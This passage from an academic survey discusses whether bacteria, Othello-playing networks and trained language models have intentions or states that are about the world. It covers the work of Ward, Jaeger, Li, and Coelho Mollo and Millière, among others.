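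Most people would give the same verdict, though the experiment doesn't quite fit the definition. Putting a coin in front of the network makes the coin easy to get, but doesn't guarantee that the network will get it no matter what it does. A proper test would be to give the network the coin and check whether it still runs.

The behavioural definition can also go wrong when applied to real systems, which aren't ideal agents. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Because its behaviour changed once the outcome seemed guaranteed, a naive use of the definition implies that it had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the remark drew attention to what the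 text was about. Telling a system that something is already the case can change its behaviour even if it wasn't trying to bring this about.

The behavioural definition may also be too broad, as Ward and his colleagues acknowledge. If sunshine keeps a room at 20 degrees, the thermostat leaves the heating off. Its policy hasn't changed, but that doesn't distinguish it from a network whose training has finished, which also follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. If a change in the network's output is enough to show an intention, a change in the thermostat's seems to be enough too. They answer that the definition is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent, which makes intention a matter of degree.

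Their definition covers the intention *with which* an agent acts. They distinguish this from an intention for the future, such as Maria's plan to take an umbrella when she goes out. A plan has to last until it is time to act, despite some distractions. *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) describes a simulated robot with states of this kind. It drives around picking up paint and learns which colour results from putting one paint on top of another. A desire for a certain colour activates what it has learned, and it forms a plan to fetch the right paint and apply it. Each intention sustains itself despite competing signals until a separate part of the network detects that its "condition of satisfaction" has been met.

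The term comes from Searle, who would presumably deny that the robot has intentions. But the model shows that a mechanism can be structured like a commitment, with a state that persists until the world matches it and then switches off. It does this only in a toy world of coloured cubes, and its designers chose which colours it would seek.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring such qualities in working AI systems to help people decide how closely to supervise them. Their test averages a system's scores, each from 0 to 4, for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They say that nobody has yet validated the test, and their worked example, a system that drafts contracts and scores about 3, is imaginary. An average also seems a poor way to detect intentions, because a high score for commitment could offset a very low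 one for foresight. A system could apparently score well on all five and still be unable to give up a result that had become worthless, which is the ability the devaluation test was meant to detect.

Ward and colleagues' definition applies equally to Bob and to a machine because it takes the agent's utilities as given, but those utilities can have very different sources. A rat learns what sugar water is worth to her by drinking it when she is thirsty, or after she has come to associate it with sickness. The CoinRun coin was worth 10 because the experimenters chose that number, and they could have trained a network to avoid coins by choosing −10. A rat that keeps wanting the wrong foods will eventually die, whereas a network that never collects a coin is not harmed unless someone deletes it.

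## The swimming bacterium and whether purpose requires life

Some biologists and philosophers think that only living things can have purposes of their own, because only living things have anything at stake. They often use the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar, because a bacterium is alive but has no nervous system, and nobody supposes that it plans anything.

### Running and tumbling

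*Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long. It swims with several thin spiral filaments, each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forwards at 20 to 30 micrometres a second. This *run* typically lasts about a second. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second. It then runs in a new, largely random direction.

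The cell can't steer towards sugar, but it can run for longer when it happens to be swimming towards it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the cell swims back and forth along a line at 25 micrometres a second, and that its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. Each pair of runs takes it 37.5 micrometres forwards and 25 back. Including two tumbles, the pair takes 2.7 seconds, so the cell moves towards the sugar at an average of nearly five micrometres a second.

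To do this, it has to respond to whether the sugar is becoming more concentrated. It compares the concentration over roughly the last second with the concentration over the three seconds before that. The comparison works like this:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme, CheA. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a small protein, which drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. The cell then tumbles more.
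2. When sugar reaches the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less.
3. Other enzymes add small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors and remove them again. The more methyl groups the receptors carry, the more active CheA is.

In the simplest model, the methyl groups change according to the rule

rate of change of methylation = *k* × (usual CheA activity − present CheA activity).

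If sugar makes CheA less active, methyl groups build up until its activity is back to normal, however much sugar there is. This buildup is slower than the binding of sugar, so the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while the binding reflects the concentration now. While the cell swims up the gradient, the methyl groups lag behind, so the cell tumbles less than usual.

This is negative feedback, and it holds the activity of CheA steady. If a system's goal were whatever its feedback regulates, the bacterium would be aiming at a normal rate of tumbling and would reach the sugar as a side effect. We need some other standard to say that it aims at the sugar.

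### A sugar it can't use

In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler reported what attracts *E. coli*. He put a fine glass tube containing a chemical into a liquid full of bacteria, and later counted how many had swum inside. Some chemicals that the cells could hardly metabolise attracted them, including fucose, which resembles the sugar galactose. Mutants that could no longer metabolise galactose still swam towards it. Some good foods, such as glycerol, did not attract them. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the chemicals themselves rather than any benefit from using them.

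A cell that swims towards fucose seems to make the same mistake as a frog that snaps at a pellet, and there is the same dispute about whether it is a mistake at all. The mutants raise a newer question, because they swim towards galactose but cannot use it. Galactose fed their ancestors, so a selection theory can say that their swimming fulfils its purpose when it takes them to galactose, and that the fault lies in their metabolism. The swimming can be judged by what helped the cell's ancestors or by what helps the cell. These standards usually agree, but for the mutants they differ.

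*E. coli* is somewhat sensitive to the second standard. Another receptor, Aer, responds to changes in the cell's own respiration and so helps the cell find conditions in which it can produce more energy. This response does depend on whether the cell can use what it finds.

### Having to produce oneself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in the 1970s. A cell's enzymes make its membrane and its other enzymes, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so they can work. When this process stops, the cell falls apart. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that it doesn't manufacture itself as a cell does.

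Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson argued that self-production makes some things good or bad for an organism. Sugar is food only because some cells can live on it, and this is true whatever anyone thinks about it. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this account. Either a cell is producing itself or it isn't, so self-production alone doesn't explain how a cell could be doing badly while still alive. He added that an organism must also be able to detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them.

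This view also provides a standard for judging an organism's parts. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, say that a heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and the rest of the body depend on it to pump at the rate they need at the time. A heart that pumps too weakly is therefore failing, even if it has no evolutionary history. Unlike a standard based on causal role, this one still applies to a heart that has just stopped, because the rest of the body needs blood while the animal is alive.

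By this standard, the mutants gain nothing by swimming towards galactose. If another mutation allowed a cell to live on fucose, fucose would be good for that cell at once, before any selection had occurred.

The theory has trouble with organisms that sacrifice themselves. Jaeger and colleagues' minimal standard is that "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so by this standard her sting is a mistake, though it seems to have succeeded. Defenders could say that the self-maintaining system is the hive. That is plausible for bees, but Pacific salmon die after spawning and have no hive. Selection theories easily explain both cases.

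### Populations and individuals

In *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, Rama (2024) argues that selection theories commit the *phylogeny fallacy*. The psychologists Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry introduced this term in 1990 for answering a question about an individual's development with a fact about the history of its species. For example, saying that a duckling follows its mother by instinct does not explain what happened inside the egg to produce that behavior.

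According to Rama, natural selection can explain why *E. coli* in general has receptors for galactose. But individual cells make mistakes, and a theory of intentionality should explain what about this cell makes it directed at something when a rock isn't, and how a cell that goes wrong differs from one that doesn't. The cell's evolutionary history explains neither. People usually object that selection theories wrongly imply that Swampman has no thoughts. Rama adds that these theories can't explain which present features of ordinary people give them thoughts.

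Rama is right that natural selection doesn't explain how a particular cell came to swim the wrong way. But calling something a mistake is different from explaining how it happened. Sunburn and a burn from a lamp could be exactly alike under a microscope. Whether a burn is sunburn depends on a cause outside the skin, but it is still a fact about that patch of skin. A cell could likewise be wrong by a standard that depends on its ancestors, while its chemistry explains what it did. Rama assumes that whatever makes the behavior a mistake must lie within the individual, which selection theorists deny.

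Rama agrees that purposes require some kind of history, because otherwise we would be explaining what a heart does now by effects it hasn't had yet. He doesn't offer a full alternative, but suggests looking for a history of causes in individuals. Self-maintenance could provide one, since your heart exists today partly because it pumped blood yesterday. Even Swampman's heart would have such a history within a few minutes.

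### Habits that keep themselves going

Much of what animals do has little to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama try to explain this by arguing that habits maintain themselves too. Acting on a habit strengthens the brain connections that produce it, much as flowing water deepens the riverbed that guides it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But a person's habits support one another, forming a network that can survive or break down. An action can therefore be good or bad for the network even if it doesn't affect the body's survival.

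They also set three conditions for goal-directed behaviour. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start, the animal must be able to correct for disturbances or find a way round obstacles, and what it does next must depend on whether it succeeded. After a success it moves on, and after a failure it adjusts, tries something else or gives up. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme does none of these things. This test improves on older tests of persistence and flexible means, which paid less attention to what happens after a failure. The bacterium would probably do badly on the test, because after a failure it can only tumble and run again.

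Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an experiment with babies aged eight to twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds, the baby reaches for A. Babies make this error more often after more trials with A, and less often if they are standing rather than sitting when the toy goes to B. Barandiaran and Rama say that repeated reaching has created a habit that draws the baby to A, while a fading memory of the toy draws it to B. They attribute the error to a lack of coordination between the two.

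This is a reasonable account of how the error happens, but it doesn't explain why reaching for A is an error. A baby that looked at A and reached for A would be perfectly coordinated and still wrong, because the toy is at B and the baby wants the toy. The gap is deliberate, since Barandiaran and Rama say their theory is about purpose and leaves content open.

Their theory also seems to weaken the connection between purpose and life. If a web of habits can supply its own standard, perhaps a robot could have such a web. They answer that an artefact's goals come from its designers or users, and that its failures typically have no consequences for it. This is true of a washing machine, but a robot could have habits that die out if they keep failing.

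### Estimating one's own fitness

Barandiaran and Rama start from purpose, but van Hateren (2020), in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, tries to derive aboutness from a process in living things. He defines an organism's fitness, *f*, as its present tendency to survive and reproduce, which falls in a drought and rises when food is plentiful. He supposes that the organism also undergoes small random changes during its life at a rate *R*, for example in how it tends to behave.

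The rate of random change, *R*, should be low when the organism is doing well, because changes will probably make things worse, and high when it is doing badly, because staying the same may kill it. But fitness, *f*, depends on everything that affects survival and reproduction, and the organism cannot measure it directly. Van Hateren conjectures that organisms have evolved an internal process that produces an estimate of *f*, called *x*, and that *R* falls as *x* rises. In his computer simulations of changing environments, organisms that adjusted *R* this way outcompeted those with the best fixed rate.

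The swimming bacterium changes direction at random, but less often when things are improving. Van Hateren's organism similarly makes random changes to itself, and makes fewer of them when it estimates that things are good.

He argues that this is where aboutness begins. The estimate helps the organism only because it resembles the organism's fitness, whereas fitness gains nothing from resembling the estimate. So the estimate is about fitness, not the other way round. In more complex organisms, parts of the process would stand for things that affect fitness, such as predators and food. A part could be wrong, as when an animal mistakes a bush for a predator, or could stand for something that doesn't exist. Swampman would have Davidson's thoughts immediately, because he would have the same internal process and the same prospects. The theory can also account for the honeybee, because fitness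 can include the benefits to her relatives.

Van Hateren says there is no independent evidence for this process yet. Even if it exists, it may not have a definite content. Suppose that *x* usually goes up and down with an animal's fitness, but also with how much fat it has stored. Van Hateren would say that *x* has to work in many circumstances, including when a well-fed animal meets a predator. But no real estimate is perfect, so if *x* stays high when the predator appears, it could be a bad estimate of fitness or a good estimate of fat. We could choose between these by asking what the process evolved to do, but van Hateren says the evolutionary past is irrelevant to what an organism's states are about now.

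He denies that organisms simulated in a computer could have intentionality, because they don't physically survive or reproduce. But that reason wouldn't exclude a machine that physically survived and reproduced.

### The argument that agency is not computational

Jaeger and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that agency is not fundamentally computational and algorithms therefore can't have it. By an algorithm they mean a finite set of instructions that a computer could carry out. The first part of their argument is about relevance:

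1. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out which features of the world matter.
2. No list or rule laid down in advance covers everything that could matter.
3. An algorithm can work only within a framework of features and rules that someone has supplied, directly or indirectly.
4. So no algorithm can fully capture how organisms pick out what matters.

Adding a second algorithm to choose the framework for the first would lead to an endless regress, because each new algorithm would need a framework of its own.

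The other part is about goals:

5. What matters to a system depends on its goals.
6. A system has goals of its own only if it produces itself and can perish.
7. Algorithms don't produce themselves, so their goals come from outside.
8. So nothing matters to an algorithm, and it is not an agent.

The bacterium is a poor example for the first part of the argument. *E. coli* finds its way with five kinds of receptor, which evolved before the individual bacterium was born. They limit what can affect its swimming, much as a programmer limits what a program can take as input. Jaeger and colleagues accept that its responses are evolved habits with very little flexibility. They think that picking out what matters is a process that includes evolution over many generations. But then most of the picking out happened as the lineage evolved, and they would need to show that a program altered by selection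 couldn't do the same. They answer that the program's target would still come from outside it, which makes the first part of the argument depend on the second.

The fourth step is also weaker than it seems. Organisms often overlook things that matter, so missing something wouldn't distinguish an algorithm from them.

As further support, Jaeger and colleagues cite a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that no algorithm can completely describe a system whose processes all depend on one another for their existence, as a cell's do. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart disputed this in 2009, arguing that the circular dependence Rosen had in mind can be expressed in the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical model of computation.

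### Models and machines

One objection is that biologists already describe the bacterium's signalling as computation. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published a mathematical model explaining how the bacterium's tumbling returns to normal at very different concentrations of a chemical. The methylation rule given above is one that engineers build into industrial controllers, which adjust a machine by adding up its past errors.

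Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate parts of what organisms do, but reply that being able to simulate a process doesn't make the process a computation. They could add that a model of signalling starts with CheA and the other proteins already in place, while a cell has to make them. But in 2012 a group at Stanford published a model of an entire bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, that included protein production. The model didn't make any actual protein, which is a good reason to deny that the program was alive. Searle gave the same reason for denying that a simulated storm is wet. But this has nothing to do with whether an algorithm can describe life completely.

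A second objection is that machines can regulate conditions they depend on. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that could return to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Defenders of the self-maintenance view can answer that such a robot doesn't make its batteries or its wheels. A robot that runs down will work again once someone recharges it, but nobody can restart a cell that has fallen apart.

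This is a real difference, but it isn't clear why having goals should depend on it. Jaeger and colleagues say that a system that can't perish, or at least suffer damage, has no reason to act. Suppose Maria drank a potion that made her indestructible. She might still want to finish her novel and find out how her daughter's exam went. One could reply that she acquired these wants while she was mortal. But then her goals would depend on her past and not on her present need to keep herself going, and the self-maintenance view was meant to be an alternative to theories that base goals on history.

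If engineers built a machine that made all its own parts and fell apart when it stopped, Jaeger and colleagues would presumably have to call it alive, even if a program controlled some of what it did. Their argument therefore counts only against programs by themselves and the machines we have now. It improves on Searle's appeal to the brain's causal powers in one way, because we can check whether a machine produces itself.

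The third objection is that being alive isn't enough to give a state content. Jaeger and colleagues partly agree. They say a bacterium's swimming can go wrong, since there may be no food at the top of the gradient, but also that a bacterium is "too simple to have a wrong model of the world". They think only more complex agents, which can revise their expectations after a failure, can be mistaken about the world. This is close to Hutto and Myin's view that simple minds are directed at things without representing them truly or falsely.

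The best candidate for content in the bacterium is the number of methyl groups on its receptors, which is a record of the recent past. But the cell uses this record only to adjust its tumbling, so we can treat it as part of an instruction, like the goose's sense that her egg is slipping. Even if the record has content, we can't tell from self-maintenance whether it is about food, about galactose or about anything that affects the receptor. Food is good for the cell, but that doesn't make the methyl groups about food, just as oxygen being good for you doesn't make your red blood cells about oxygen.

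Thompson and others who share his view can reply that an organism can make sense of its surroundings without representing them, so they never needed to find content in a bacterium. This position is consistent, but it means they need something besides life to explain how a belief can be false.

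## Trained language models and whether their states are about the world

A language model isn't alive and has never tasted sugar, but it can write true and false sentences about sugar. It is a neural network that estimates which word comes next in a stretch of text. (It actually works with "tokens", which can be parts of words.) It turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, and transforms these lists in a series of layers. During training, a procedure compares the network's estimate with the word that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the network to make that word more probable. The procedure only checks words against other words, so it isn't obvious how any state of the network could be about sugar rather than the word "sugar".

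It is hard to investigate whether the states of large language models are about the world, because these models deal with nearly every subject that people write about. Some researchers have therefore studied small networks that learn a single board game.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white starts with discs on D5 and E4. Black can play C5, because this traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5.

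Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello. They treated each list of moves as a sentence and each of the sixty squares that start empty as a word. The lists did not state that C5 is next to D5 or that discs have colours.

After the network had trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network and 5.17% for one trained on a much smaller collection of human championship games. Li and colleagues also found evidence that the network hadn't simply memorised the games. They trained another network without any games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games, and it still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

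A person looking for a legal move in a new game would need to know where the discs were. Li and colleagues looked for this information inside the network with *probes*. A probe is a small separate program that takes the network's internal numbers partway through a game and learns to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. A powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also trained probes on a network with random settings, and those misclassified about 26.2%.

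A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the network's numbers partway through a calculation until the probe's output for one square changed. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. For example, if D5 were black in the opening position, black could no longer play C5 or D6 but could play F3.

The researchers made a thousand such edits and compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. For another thousand edits, corresponding to boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

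These probes had to be fairly complicated. Simple ones, which only take weighted sums of the network's numbers, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple probes do work if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by colour. The network represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. The new probes were right about as many as 99.6% of squares. To flip a disc, the researchers only had to add one vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Since a simple probe can do very little calculation of its own, its success suggests that the network had already computed the state of the board.

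But the board doesn't fully explain the network's moves. From about halfway through a game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Fewer squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may also have a shortcut. Editing the board still changed the network's predictions late in the game.

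Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't reveal the overall layout of the board. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on the same two collections of games. After training on all the computer-generated games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, although it should have stayed below 0.2% if errors on each move were independent. So the models may not track the board as reliably as their one-move scores suggest.

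Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a simple transformation that would turn one model's internal states into another's. In the harder version of this test, they didn't give the procedure any pairs of corresponding states. They report up to 99% accuracy, and conclude that a model trained on one kind of data can overcome Harnad's symbol grounding problem. The match is good evidence that the models learned the same structure, but they all trained on the same lists, so that structure could have come from the lists.

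### The board or the moves

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match in structure gives a state content only if the system exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. The Othello network seems to meet this condition. It does well because its states match the board, and when an experimenter changes the states, its moves change accordingly. Haugeland's dominoes did not meet the condition because, although they matched the pegs in peg solitaire, nobody playing with them depended on the match.

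The states could still be about the moves rather than the board. The moves so far determine the position, so any state that carries information about one also carries information about the other. The unreachable boards are slight evidence against this reading, since no list of legal moves leads to them, yet the edited network predicted the right moves for them. A state that only sorted lists of moves into types would have no type for these boards, so the network seems to have something more like a diagram, with a part for each square that can vary separately.

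However, a diagram needn't depict any particular thing. No one played the 20 million games, so there were no discs for the network's states to be about. If the states are about anything beyond the lists of moves, they are presumably about positions in an abstract game, which people could also play with coloured lamps instead of discs.

If somebody recorded a real match and wrote down one move wrongly, the network's state would fit the record and not the board. This would be a mistake only if the state is about the board rather than the position that the record implies. Nothing about training on generated games favours either interpretation. A network trained on human games could in principle learn to allow for such recording errors, because the later moves in the record would come from the real board.

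### Five meanings of "grounding"

Most language models learn from text about real things, but a well-known thought experiment suggests that this gives us no better reason to think their states are about the world. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages along an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself.

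Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be detected if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Current chatbots often answer such questions sensibly, so perhaps the octopus could too. But even if neither person noticed the change, the octopus's messages might not be about coconuts, because it has only ever connected signals with other signals.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model is in the same position. They restate Harnad's problem with vectors in place of symbols, asking how a list of numbers can be about something in the world without depending on people to interpret it. They revised the argument extensively in 2025, and the paper was published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026.

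Coelho Mollo and Millière think that people confuse the issue by using "grounding" in five senses:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing it stands for, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both connected to the city.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to representations from the senses and from movement. Your concept of football, for example, may be linked to memories of kicking a ball.
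- *Relational grounding* connects it to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers do when they make sure they are using a word in the same way.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects it to a store of information. MYCIN, an early medical program, looked up symptoms in a collection of rules about infections.

Only referential grounding connects words to the world rather than to other representations. If "dog" gets its meaning from a mental image, we still have to explain why the image is of a dog, and if it gets its meaning from a database, we have to explain what the entries are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow one partial exception. The meaning of a logical word such as "and", unlike that of "coconut", may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, in which case a model could learn it from text alone. Cojocariu (2026), in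 *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks the grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that only referential grounding matters to it.

### Training as selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories, such as Millikan's, that explain a state's content by the function it was selected for. In their version, a state is about something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. It has that function because selection or learning kept it for carrying that information.

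Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to satisfy. People write about the world partly in response to what happens in it, so their writing carries information about it, and so do the states of a model trained on that writing. The connection is indirect, but most people have also only heard about enriched uranium from others, and their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language model as one more link in the chain that passes such information along.

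The second condition is harder. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next word, and it can do this well or badly whether or not the sentence is true. But before companies release a chatbot, they usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 30%. If judges pick "Canberra" as the more accurate answer, a method called direct preference optimisation adjusts the network to make "Canberra" more probable and "Sydney" less so.

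After many corrections of this kind, the states that still influence the model's answers tend to be those that helped make answers accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training selected these states for carrying information about capitals, chemicals and so on, and that whether the states are correct therefore depends on the world. A model that often gets its facts wrong can still have such states, just as a vervet monkey's call can mean there is an eagle even if most of the calls are false alarms.

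Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can be enough in some domains. There are far more possible descriptions than situations. A network that stored every description separately would need an enormous memory, whereas one with a state that tracked the situation could use that state to predict all the descriptions of it. Training therefore tends to favour such states. Their main example is the Othello network, but they admit that games are unusual in having explicit rules and a fixed set of pieces and moves.

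Evidence about larger models is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a chatbot's internal states refer to things and can be true or false. They rely partly on studies in which probes recovered information about the world from such states, as Li's probes did with the board. These studies make it plausible that the first condition holds. The second condition depends on why the model has those states, which we can't learn from a probe.

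Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should decide whether a model has intentionality, when that stage isn't why today's models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether its states are about anything. Many simple animals have states that are about things, and a machine could produce impressive text that meant nothing.

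This reply is fair, but some of the oddness remains. Before the extra training, a model may already have a state that makes it answer "Canberra", and the training may leave that state almost unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an extreme case in which one model has had both stages of training, and another has had only the first stage but by coincidence has exactly the same numbers. They say some states would be about the world in the fully trained model but not in the other. A model that acquired those numbers with no training would be in Swampman's position, and none of its states would be about anything.

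More surprisingly, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. On their account, grounding depends on whether success in the world has shaped the system's states. CLIP, a network that learns to match photographs with their captions, links its vectors for words to vectors for images. But it succeeds whenever it pairs the right image with the right caption, so its training may not have selected any state for tracking what the photographs show. Similarly, if we attach a language model to a robot only to translate commands, the robot's successes and failures don't change the model.

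Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's later summary on The Brains Blog, asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller, whose settings engineers also adjust until it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that it may not differ in this respect. They say that a system can have states with content without understanding anything, being conscious or having a mind, so they can consistently attribute a little content to a controller. But attributing content in this sense tells us little about whether a machine could have thoughts.

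### Truth, or what people believe

If the judges all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the procedure would make "Sydney" more probable, and it would be working exactly as it did before. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, objects that the extra training directs a model's states towards human beliefs, as expressed in people's writing and their judgements of answers. It says that before this training the states represent only statistics about which words occur together.

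People's beliefs connect a language model to the world, much as light connects a frog's eye to a fly. But a frog that responds to a pattern of light with no fly behind it goes hungry, whereas a model that repeats a false belief gets the same reward as one that tells the truth, provided the judges share the belief. So Coelho Mollo and Millière can't simply rely on the comparison with vervet monkeys. A monkey never benefited from looking up at a cloud, but when a model agrees with a mistaken judge, that helps preserve the state that produced its answer.

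They could reply that most of the judges' beliefs are true, and that companies ask judges to choose accurate answers rather than popular ones. The first point doesn't help, because it only means that truth and belief usually occurred together, as the coin and the end wall did in CoinRun. The second relies on what the companies and the judges intended. Fodor objected that Dretske's early theory explains one mind's intentionality by another's if it makes content depend on what a teacher intends. The same objection applies here.

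Coelho Mollo and Millière think the traditional worry about determinate content is misguided, because they treat theories of representation as scientific explanations, not metaphysics. But this case of indeterminacy has practical consequences, since whether a model's states follow the facts or common opinion matters a great deal for predicting what it will say when most people are wrong.

Researchers could test this much as they tested the CoinRun network, by training a model only on questions the judges get right and then asking it questions they would get wrong. If a state that controlled the model's answers still tracked the facts, that would support Coelho Mollo and Millière, whereas tracking the judges' mistakes would favour the ICML paper. Neither result would be decisive, because on a theory of selected function, a state's content depends on why training kept it, not on what it does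 in new cases. We would also need to search the training record for cases where the truth conflicted with the judges' beliefs, and check which of the two training had rewarded.

The objection is weaker when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A company can reward a model for writing a program that runs correctly, whether or not anyone expected it to. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robots whose training combines images, language and the robot's own movements, so that some internal states persist because they help the robot achieve a certain result. A robot that is wrong about where a cup is will fail to pick it up, even if everyone in the room makes the same mistake.

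The ICML paper adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned. A model that represented only what doctors believe would still give good medical advice wherever doctors are right. If so, we can learn little from the quality of a model's advice about which view is correct.

Cojocariu makes the related complaint that a model borrows its connection to the world from the people who judge its answers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly says that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths. Both are right that models depend on people, but this dependence doesn't settle what the models' states are about. Someone who learns about Napoleon's exile from an encyclopedia depends on its writers,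 who could have misled her, but her belief is about Napoleon without anyone having to interpret it.

Unlike the model, she didn't get everything in her mind through other people's words. She has seen land and water, even if she has never seen Elba. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on other people makes it substantially different from the biological case. If their argument works, it shows that a model's states could be about things without anyone interpreting them. It doesn't show how aboutness could begin with such a model, because somebody had to discover uranium before anyone could write about it.

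Cojocariu also argues that no test within language can settle whether a model is grounded. This seems right about conversation, since a sufficiently capable system could answer every question we asked without being grounded. Studying a model's internal states and training record would provide a different kind of evidence, but it would persuade only people who already accept that selection can give content to a state.

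### What people use the system for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that the parts of a language model get their functions from what people use the model for, rather than from its training history. ("Etiological" functions depend on a thing's causal history, as selected functions do.) On this view, if people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering factual questions is its *deployment function*, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting words.

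One difficulty is that nobody designed the internal states of a language model or knows what most of them do. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted their concrete to survive in the sea. The paper says that forming the plates was a function of the minerals, because that is how they helped the concrete serve its purpose. Likewise, if a state helps a chatbot answer questions by carrying information about capitals, it has the function of carrying that information, whatever its history, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

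Unlike a mere causal role, this kind of function allows for malfunction. It also avoids the strange results about identical models with different histories, since two copies that people use in the same way have the same functions. The paper's main argument is that researchers who study the insides of a model usually want to predict its failures and improve its performance at its current job. For this purpose, the relevant evidence is how people use the system and what each part contributes to that use.

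But researchers sometimes need to describe a state that contributes nothing to the task. Suppose we used the CoinRun network to collect coins scattered around a level. A state that tracked the end wall wouldn't help, so it would have no deployment function and, on this account, no content. Yet we would want to mention both the state and the wall to explain why the network kept running past the coins.

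The account also makes content depend on other people's purposes. If a novelist and a student use copies of the same chatbot, a false sentence about Napoleon may be a success for the novelist and a failure for the student, although the same thing happened inside both machines. The coin detector's content changed in the same way when someone shipped it to Panama. This may be a good way to talk about tools, but it gives a language model only derived intentionality.

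Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar result by treating a language model as a model in the scientist's sense, like a scale model of a bridge. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers put together, and doesn't directly represent the world. People mostly use it to generate invented examples of such text.

### Sentences without a speaker

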